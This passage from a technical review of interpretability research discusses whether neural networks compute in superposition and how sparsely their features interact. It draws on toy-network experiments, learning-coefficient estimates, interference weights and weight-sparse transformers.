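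In 2023 experiments with p = 53, the estimated learning coefficient λ did not grow noticeably with the number of such circuits. Networks learned between four and seven of them, and their estimates were within about 10% of one another. If each circuit added the same amount to λ, a network with seven would have a λ 75% higher than one with four.

The sum and product rules suggest why. The coefficients of two circuits add if the network needs both, but if either circuit is enough on its own, the loss behaves more like a product and only the smaller coefficient counts. The measured values were about twice the theoretical value for one circuit, which would fit a network that needs any two of its circuits. But the loss of a network with several circuits was lower than a simple product would predict, so the explanation is incomplete. These circuits can substitute for one another, whereas circuits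 in superposition usually compute different functions, so the modular-addition result gives no reason to think that a network can add circuits in superposition without raising the learning coefficient.

A later study complicates the picture. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues trained networks whose neurons square their inputs. For a typical solution with K neurons, they derived

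λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, with one free direction from rescaling, so it adds 3p − 1 effective parameters, or 158 when p = 53. The estimated learning coefficients grew in proportion to the width, even though networks of every width learned the task. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, networks with about three times as many parameters had only slightly higher estimates.

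The two results need not conflict, because the architectures and training differed. If a wide network spreads the task over all its neurons, all their weights matter. If it uses only some of them, the formula applies with K replaced by the number of distinct working neurons. The number of circuits and the number of neurons involved can therefore affect λ differently, and neither experiment varied how many functions share a neuron.

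Cullen and colleagues also tracked λ during training. It rose to a peak while the network memorised the training examples, then fell as the network began to answer new ones correctly. Training accuracy barely changed while λ fell. In the polygon sequence, by contrast, estimated λ rose as the loss dropped.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures how much computing in superposition raises the learning coefficient. The polygon networks only store features, and Chen and colleagues' data never activate two features at once, so interference never disturbs an active feature. The polygon networks also don't need the weights that pass signals from one circuit layer to the next.

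*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes trained networks that seem to compute more functions than they have neurons, with errors spread evenly across the functions. Someone could now measure the learning coefficient λ of such networks, but there appears to be no published estimate.

Such an estimate would need care because these networks minimise the fourth power of the error, so they may not be at a minimum of the squared error. Using the behavioural loss would avoid this problem. The sampler would also have to detect weak interference. With γ = 1, it takes about 55,000 data points for a single coupling of 0.01 to contribute half of its full value to the estimate.

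## Do small networks learn to compute in superposition?

People chose the weights in the constructions and the rotation host described earlier, but the modularity argument is about the weights that training produces. Researchers have trained several small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons. Some share neurons sparsely and others connect everything to everything, depending on the task and on how the loss treats errors.

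### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues used the most studied of these tasks to test parameter decomposition. The task is to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 ReLU neurons. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix assigns each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, which the neurons read from and write to. A residual connection adds the inputs directly to the neurons' output, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(x).

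The obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the squared error is 1/6 on average, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute all 100 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The 100 directions are not exactly at right angles, so the residual connection delivers each input together with small amounts of the other 99. To correct for this, the neurons have to fit

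y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The entries of the mixing matrix M are the overlaps between the directions, with the sign reversed. In 1,000 dimensions a typical overlap is about 0.03. If only the seventh input is active, with value 1, the neurons should output 1 in the seventh position and roughly 0.03 or −0.03 in each of the others.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target, which allowed them to vary M:

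- With M = 0 and sparse inputs, the network did no better than 0.0833.
- With a random M, it beat 0.0833 again. A random symmetric M reproduced the original results almost exactly.
- As they raised the standard deviation of M's entries from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until about 0.03 and then rose.
- When they trained a network with mixing and then continued without it, the loss immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution.

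Braun and colleagues suggested that the residual connection made the network easier to train but did not itself lower the loss. The last test rules this out, as the original post of June 2025 explains.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

A short calculation shows why, without mixing, the network does no better than the obvious solution, which gets 50 inputs right and ignores the other 50. Suppose that only one input is active at a time, with value 1. The 100 possible output vectors form a 100 × 100 matrix, and the target is the identity matrix. Each output is a weighted sum of 50 neurons, so the network's matrix has rank at most 50. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the total squared error of such a matrix is at least 50. The obvious solution has exactly this error, because each ignored input adds 1.

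Solutions that share neurons can at best match this total. They are also at a disadvantage when several inputs are active, because a positive input and a negative one can partly cancel in a shared neuron.

With mixing, the target for positive inputs becomes I + M, where I is the identity matrix. Some directions now contribute more to the target than others, so 50 neurons can cover the largest ones. For a random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the minimum error from 50 to about 28. Leaving out the mixing terms for negative inputs adds about 10. The total of 38 corresponds to a loss of about 0.063, close to what the trained network achieved. This is an estimate, since it ignores that ReLU outputs cannot be negative.

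The trained weights fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the span of the top 50 singular vectors of I + M. Weights they built by hand from M alone beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained network, which they do not claim to have fully explained. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. For M = 0, however, the rank argument gives the same answer without an experiment, at least when one input is active at a time.

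The mixing term may also explain why, in the parameter decompositions described earlier, this network's output weights seemed to act as a single component that every function uses. A term that connects every input to every output would be hard to divide into 100 separate circuits.

### Penalising large errors more heavily

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time. The network still learned half of the functions and ignored the rest when trained with the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

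They used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean) to measure how evenly the error was spread. If half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, the coefficient is 1. Squared error gave 0.999. The other exponents (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8) gave between 0.028 and 0.046, and the results varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds.

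An idealised code shows why the exponent matters. Suppose that each feature uses five of the 50 neurons and shares exactly one of them with each of 45 other features. The readout for a feature averages its five neurons. If one feature is active with value 1, its own reading is 1, and 45 others wrongly read 0.2. Multiplying all the readings by a constant below 1 reduces these leaks but makes the correct output too small. The table gives the average total error per active feature:

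| Solution | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 features computed, 50 ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared code, full strength | 1.80 | 0.072 |
| Shared code, best constant | 0.64 | 0.025 |

A better readout could reduce the 0.64 to 0.5, but the rank argument rules out anything lower. With the fourth power, the shared code has about a twentieth of the error of the obvious solution, because many small leaks then add much less error than one large mistake.

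The best constant for the fourth power is about 0.71, so this code should output too little. The trained network also outputs too little, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of the target's 1.

Linsefors (2026), in *MSE loss does not generate superposition*, calls squared error unusually bad for training toy models of superposition. But the networks that formed the pentagons and hexagons described earlier were trained with squared error. Those networks apply a ReLU after the readout, which can remove small leaks completely, so the rank argument does not apply to them. The task of Braun and colleagues has nothing after the readout. Shi and colleagues also caution that this comparison doesn't establish a general difference between what training needs to store features and what it needs to compute with them.

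### Codes of five to seven neurons

In the network trained on the fourth power, the input weights fall into two groups, near 0.34 and near −0.02. A feature's code is the set of neurons with large weights from that feature. Each code contains five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. The network computes the ReLU because a positive input switches on the neurons in its code and a negative input keeps them off.

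Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codes by placing the activations that one feature produced on the neurons of another feature's code. The second feature's output was then always the largest. The output therefore depends more on which neurons are active than on their exact activations.

The output weights nearly match (cosine similarity 0.996) a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Replacing the output weights with this pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%. When the researchers imposed this constraint throughout training, the loss was only 5% higher.

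They then rebuilt the network from a list of codes and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a code, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. This also let them try codes that no network had learned. In an even code, every feature uses the same number of neurons and every neuron serves the same number of features.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
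|---|---|
| Trained codes, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Even code with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Random code with small overlaps | 1.36 |
| Even code, overlaps not reduced | 1.67 |
| Random code, overlaps not reduced | 1.90 |
| 50 features computed, 50 ignored | About 28 |

An even code with small overlaps does as well as the trained codes under the same restriction. It therefore matters little which neurons are used for which feature. The earlier count of arrangements in the rotation host assumed a choice between interchangeable codes, and a trained network appears to have such a choice here. Its many equivalent solutions would add to the total volume that a Bayesian learner assigns to shared codes.

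Some of the structure is still unexplained. Neurons that belong to more codes have smaller weights, and this accounts for about two thirds of the variation among the large weights. But weights fitted to a perfectly even code vary almost as much. A network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its error evenly (coefficient of variation 0.06), but the researchers did not check whether its codes had the same form.

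Borobia and colleagues trained 400 networks on this kind of task and found the same difference between the two losses at every width they tried. They also asked how many on/off features can be active at once with every feature still reliably detectable by a threshold on a weighted sum of neurons. The table shows this limit for networks with twice as many features as neurons.

| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Squared error | Untrained random code |
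|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

Training therefore raises the limit by only one or two active features over a random code, and the ratio of the trained limit to the random one falls from 1.42 to 1.18 as the networks get wider. Training only the readout of a random code did not raise its limit, so the improvement comes from the codes. Much of the ability to share neurons comes from having many randomly overlapping codes, which training then makes more even.

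### Dense circuits for pairwise ANDs

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs, the task for which Hänni and colleagues proved that sparse random codes are enough. In the main experiments, three inputs were active at a time. A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons fed a linear readout with one output for each of the 4,950 pairs. (The readout also had duplicate and unused outputs, which do not matter here.)

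Training found a dense solution. Each neuron gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in the choice. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to the weights they give them. With a bias of 0.05 and the third active input left out, the outputs are:

| Inputs | Both weights positive (A) | Only the first positive (B₁) | Only the second positive (B₂) | Both negative (C) | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
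|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the second on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first on | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. Any other active input disturbs these values, but the readout averages over many neurons in each class. Other combinations of the four classes give other logic gates, so the same neurons could also compute those.

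Newgas explains approximately why training produces the dense circuit rather than the sparse one. When s of the m inputs are active in a layer of d neurons, the variance of a reading is proportional to s²/d in the dense circuit and to s/(√d · log² m) in the sparse circuit. The dense circuit has more noise in each neuron but averages over many more neurons, so its readings have lower variance when few inputs are active.

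The experiment is also too small for the connections in the sparse construction to be sparse. With m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 neurons, the construction connects each input to each neuron with probability log² m/√d, or about 0.67 if the constant is 1. The result shows what training does at this size but does not test the theory's prediction for very wide layers.

The circuits stayed dense even when the layer had 4,950 neurons, enough to give every AND its own neuron. This is the most relevant result for the modularity argument, since separate circuits with no interference were possible and training did not produce them. Newgas attributes this partly to weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Reading a value from one neuron with a weight of 1 adds 1 to this sum, while reading it from 100 neurons with weights of 0.01 adds only 0.01.

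The starting point may also matter. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the trained readout followed a similar pattern, and learned two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Gradient descent starts with a dense layer from which a readout can already approximate every AND, so separating the circuits may do little to lower the loss. With ten or more active inputs, some networks left the first layer near its initial values and others just added the two inputs.

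The requirement to compute every pair may also favour dense circuits. Shi and colleagues report that when Adler and others trained networks on formulas made of selected ANDs, the learned weights showed output channels like those of Adler and Shavit.

### A learned Bloom filter

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a one-layer network to recognise which few tokens from a large vocabulary were present in its input. The input was a sum of those tokens' vectors with random positive weights, and the network had to give each token present an equal probability.

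The network appears to have learned something close to a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording which items belong to a set. Each item has a code, which is a small set of positions in a row of switches. Adding an item turns on all the switches in its code, and the filter reports an item as present if all the switches in its code are on. It never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports one that was never added, because other items have turned on all its switches.

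In the trained network, each token has large positive weights to a seemingly random subset of neurons, which acts as its code. The hidden layer brings the neurons in the active tokens' codes to roughly the same level, even those shared by several tokens. The readout then compares each token's code with the set of active neurons. The pattern of large input weights exactly matched the pattern of negative output weights. When the network made a mistake, it usually gave one extra token about the same probability as the correct ones, like a false positive in a Bloom filter.

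This changes the usual effect of overlap. If the active tokens share neurons, they turn on fewer neurons in total, which makes a false match less likely. Gibson also notes that the positive weights can vary considerably as long as each token's total is about right. That suggests some freedom in the weights, though nobody has measured it. The explanation does not account for how close to equal the probabilities are, and Gibson stresses that there is no evidence of Bloom filters in language models.

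### How much the learned circuits interact

Even in the sparse codes, features interact a lot at this size. In the fourth-power network, a feature uses about 5.5 neurons and shares each with about ten other features, so it may share a neuron with up to 54 of the other 99. If the readout averaged a feature's neurons, each overlapping feature would add a mean squared error of about 0.0001, the loss scale used in earlier examples. All 54 together would add more than 50 times as much. The pseudoinverse reduces this error but cannot remove it.

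Sparse codes could still keep interaction weak in wider layers. If each feature used just as few neurons in a layer with 5,000 neurons and 10,000 features, it would share neurons with only about 0.5% of the other features. Most pairs of circuits would then have no direct connection, and changing one of a feature's large input weights would mainly affect about ten other features.

Widening a dense layer does not separate its circuits in this way. In Newgas's network, every pair of inputs shares every neuron, and every neuron contributes to every AND. His approximate formula gives a typical readout weight of about 0.04 from a neuron to a given AND. If one neuron's output changes by 0.1, each AND changes by only about 0.004, but the total squared error over all 4,950 ANDs is about 0.07, or 700 times the same loss scale. This is the case described earlier, in which many individually harmless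 couplings together remove most of the freedom.

The original modularity argument would hardly apply to a dense solution of this kind. But the experiment does not refute the claim that training favours degeneracy, because weight decay gave the dense solution an advantage unrelated to free directions, and nobody has compared its learning coefficient with that of a solution with separate neurons.

### Noise and depth

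Linsefors found in preliminary work that circuits connected sparsely only after she added noise to the inputs. This finding and Newgas's formulas both suggest that deeper networks would need sparser connections.

In Newgas's experiments, inactive inputs are exactly zero, so a neuron connected to all 100 inputs gets interference only from the few that are active. Noise of size 0.1 on every input would add about as much variance as one more active input. Since the dense circuit loses its advantage as more inputs become active, enough noise should favour sparser connections.

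But networks can learn sparse codes without noise, as the fourth-power network did. Linsefors also used squared error, which she has said was probably the wrong choice because it lets a network place two circuits on exactly the same neurons. A comment on the 2025 post makes a similar point about storage: squared error depends on the average squared overlap between features, so a few identical pairs can add as much error as many slight overlaps. The experiments differ in task, loss and regularisation, so they do not show which of these determines whether circuits are sparse or dense.

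All these networks have only one computing layer, so they cannot show propagation error. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's theory, this error is the main reason for circuits to use few neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition still arises in networks with several layers, and whether training would produce anything like the error-correcting layers of Hänni and colleagues.

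## Do language models show sparse interactions between features?

Toy networks show what training can produce, but the modularity argument is meant to apply to large models too. Researchers have looked for weak interactions in language models in three ways. Some study the neurons and weights of a network as trained. Others express the network's activations along different directions while keeping its outputs the same. Others force networks to be sparse during training. Results from this third approach show that sparse solutions exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

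### The Local Interaction Basis

In 2024, Apollo Research tested the ideas of Bushnaq and colleagues directly. A network might be modular along directions other than its neurons, so the researchers designed a change of axes, the Local Interaction Basis, that should reveal any such structure. It removes two of the sources of free directions described earlier, dependent activations and dependent gradients, in two steps:

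1. Find the principal components of a layer's activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Drop those with almost no variation and rescale the rest so that all vary equally.
2. For every input, calculate how each feature in the next layer responds to a small change along each remaining direction. A singular value decomposition of all these derivatives gives new axes, ordered by their effect on the next layer. Drop the axes with no effect and scale the others by the size of their effect.

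The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards because the second step uses the next layer's new axes. It gives the sparsest possible interactions on a single input, but for a whole dataset it is a reasonable guess that the researchers have not proved to be the best choice.

They measured the interaction between two features with integrated gradients. This method scales a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up each feature's contribution to a feature in the next layer. They took the root mean square over the dataset so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel. They then removed interactions, weakest first, and counted how many had to remain for the network to keep its performance. To find modules, they ran a clustering algorithm on the logarithms of the interaction strengths, following the coupling formula.

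The table compares the new basis with principal components alone:

| Network | Performance to maintain | Interactions needed | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, five networks | Accuracy above 99.9% | Fewer in the attention layer of all five, and in the feed-forward layer of three | Clear in one hand-picked network, less clear in others |
| CIFAR-10 image classifiers, five networks | Accuracy within 0.1 percentage points | Fewer in every layer of all five | A path that separates animals from vehicles |
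| TinyStories-1M | Loss increase below 0.1 | Fewer in every attention and feed-forward layer | None |
| GPT2-small | Loss increase below 0.1 | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results | None |

The image classifiers gave the clearest result. They had 60 neurons in each hidden layer, so about 3,600 interactions were possible between the two hidden layers, but about 25 were enough. One direction in each layer was mainly responsible for distinguishing animals from vehicles. Setting it to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

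In GPT2-small, Apollo Research could remove 80% to 95% of interactions in either basis while allowing the loss to rise by 0.1, an increase the researchers describe as relatively large. Two layers of 768 features have about 590,000 possible interactions, so removing 95% still leaves over 29,000. The first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others they examined had no clear meaning. In their summary, the researchers describe the gain in sparsity as slight for TinyStories-1M and nonexistent for GPT2-small.

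### Superposition or no modules?

The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and the triangle of three features in two dimensions shows how this assumption could make it fail. Suppose each feature drives only its own output, so three of the nine possible connections exist. A basis for the plane has two axes, which gives six possible connections to the outputs. Each axis can be at right angles to at most one of the three feature directions, so at least four of the six connections are nonzero. A computation with a third of its possible connections therefore appears to have at least two thirds of them.

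Alternatively, the language models may have no modules. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the method was also unreliable on modular addition, where researchers already knew that networks use separate frequencies. The clustering algorithm only approximates the measure of modularity that the theory requires, and the method ignores the free directions that come from synchronised neurons.

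Some evidence supports the superposition explanation. Sparse autoencoders can produce more features than a layer has dimensions, and the researchers found these features easier to interpret than their own, though they call this a subjective impression. But if GPT-2 rarely has more circuit pieces than neurons, as Bushnaq's early results suggest, superposition may not be the whole problem. The experiment supports weak interactions in the re-described image classifiers, and partly in the modular addition network, but not in either language model.

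### Interference weights

Even if researchers knew the right features, the connections between them could still look dense. Suppose one layer writes the triangle's three features into two dimensions and the next layer reads them along the same directions. Each feature then connects to itself with a weight of 1 and to each of the other two with a weight of −1/2. All nine connections are nonzero, though the computation needs only the three from each feature to itself.

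Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the other six interference weights, which are connections between unrelated features that exist only because the features share dimensions. Their number can grow quickly. In one of the toy networks, a layer of 20 dimensions holds 100 features, so 2,000 parameters determine 10,000 feature-to-feature connections, or virtual weights. The intended computation, which copies each feature to itself, uses 100 of these connections.

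Researchers cannot always remove interference weights by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues trained a network on a harder task, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions. The target computation had about 200 of 16,384 possible connections. In the trained network, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

There are other ways to tell them apart:

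- Remove a connection and measure the loss. The loss should rise if the connection is real, and fall or stay the same if it is interference.
- Train the virtual weights directly, without forcing them through the narrow layer. Interference weights should mostly disappear, since nothing requires them any more.
- Train another network from a different random starting point. In the simplest toy network, the real weights were positive in both versions, while the interference weights were unrelated.

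Testing every connection in a large model takes too much computation, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues also tried measures that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect on its target. These were better at finding the most important connections than at finding all the real ones.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the removal test to a one-layer transformer. The model's 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only raise the loss, but it has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it.

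Removing the least effective 70% of these connections raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the remaining 30% is nearly 100 million connections, or 34 times the number of parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections lowered the loss on average. An estimated 2.4% of connections provided 90% of the benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections. The researchers conclude that this description of the model is still dense, and suspect that a better choice of features would make it sparser.

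So far, this supports only moderately sparse interaction, and only in a re-described network. It is also weak evidence about free directions, because the virtual weights are products of the model's actual weight matrices, and removing one does not correspond to any change in the parameters. A parameter that contributes to a thousand useless connections and one useful one is still constrained by the useful one.

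### Transformers trained with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoided the problem of finding the right description by changing how they trained the models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

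They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. The nodes in these circuits were neurons, attention channels, and points where the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with all the other nodes frozen at their average activations. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same training loss.

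The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so the circuit is nearly a module. Freezing a circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance on its task.

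More complicated circuits were less isolated. The main components of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other components that Gao and colleagues left out have another 1,217. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be inherently useful to a network.

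The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. With the total number of parameters fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the training loss. Wider models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Some of the extra computation comes from using hardware and training methods that suit dense matrices. The rise in loss is more relevant here because it means that ordinary training, which reduces loss, favors sharing weights between circuits.

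Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. They then tested the best rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the change in loss, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule could apply to no more than half of all positions. These are the shares of nonzero weights that reliably passed:

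| Model | Training | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | About 99% of weights zero | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model, sparse version | About 98% of weights zero | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model, dense version | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Ordinary | 0.4% |

Few weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, and small effects are harder to measure reliably. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects, so this measurement difficulty does not seem to explain the whole gap. Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights had no short rule that passed.

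Drori repeated the sparse training and found that some of the resulting circuits, though small and interpretable, did not match the model's actual computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning vision transformers made their weights more modular but their circuits larger. The dense model's circuits contained 7.3% of its attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. Modular weights, such as those Filan and others found in image networks, therefore do not by themselves establish that the computation is modular.

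To connect their results to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other type. This suggests that the dense model represents the same information, but not that its connections are sparse. So far, the small circuits are evidence of weak interaction between features only in networks trained to be sparse.

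### Error correction in ordinary models

An ordinary language model could keep interactions between features weak by arranging their directions to overlap as little as possible, or by suppressing the interference in later layers.

Borobia and colleagues found no sign that language models arrange their features especially efficiently. In 40 published matrices of directions from language models, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, the mean squared interference under the best linear readout was between 0.55% and 20% above the theoretical minimum described earlier. Random directions came within 0.05% of that minimum. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7%, so most of the excess reflects what the model had learned. The excess arises because some features overlap with the rest more than others do. This unevenness might be sensible if some features matter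 more, since the calculation weights them all equally.

There is better evidence that models suppress interference. As described earlier, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that language models tolerate disturbances that mix several concepts slightly better than disturbances along one concept, which gives an exponent q above 2. In the main experiment, they rotated activation vectors in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B without changing their length. They compared six kinds of direction:

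| Directions | Mean q | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from pairs of contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

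The randomly paired activations are the strictest control, because the researchers built them the same way as the concept directions but without a shared concept. Mean q for the concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across five other models and different layers, texts and ways of measuring the effect. As the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones, q fell steadily to about 2.

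An exponent above 2 matters because it allows a layer to have more specially sensitive directions than dimensions, which it needs if its features are in superposition. When the exponent q is 2, the number of such directions can't exceed the number of dimensions.

The measured values may be too low, because the concept directions probably only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, q was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. If q were 3.4 in a language model, a disturbance spread over 1,000 features would have to be about four times as large as one along a single feature to have the same effect, compared with 1.6 times at q = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't rely much on the toy network's exact values, since it has only two layers and an unusual activation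 function.

They also discuss other explanations. For example, a model might push disturbed activations back towards those that ordinary text produces, without correcting individual features. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with a high q and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high q is not enough to identify a feature.

Unlike the other results, this one is evidence that features interact weakly in language models as trained, although the effect is modest. It concerns the combined effect of many layers, so it does not show that the connections between features are sparse. Neighbouring layers could have dense connections with a lot of interference that later layers partly remove.
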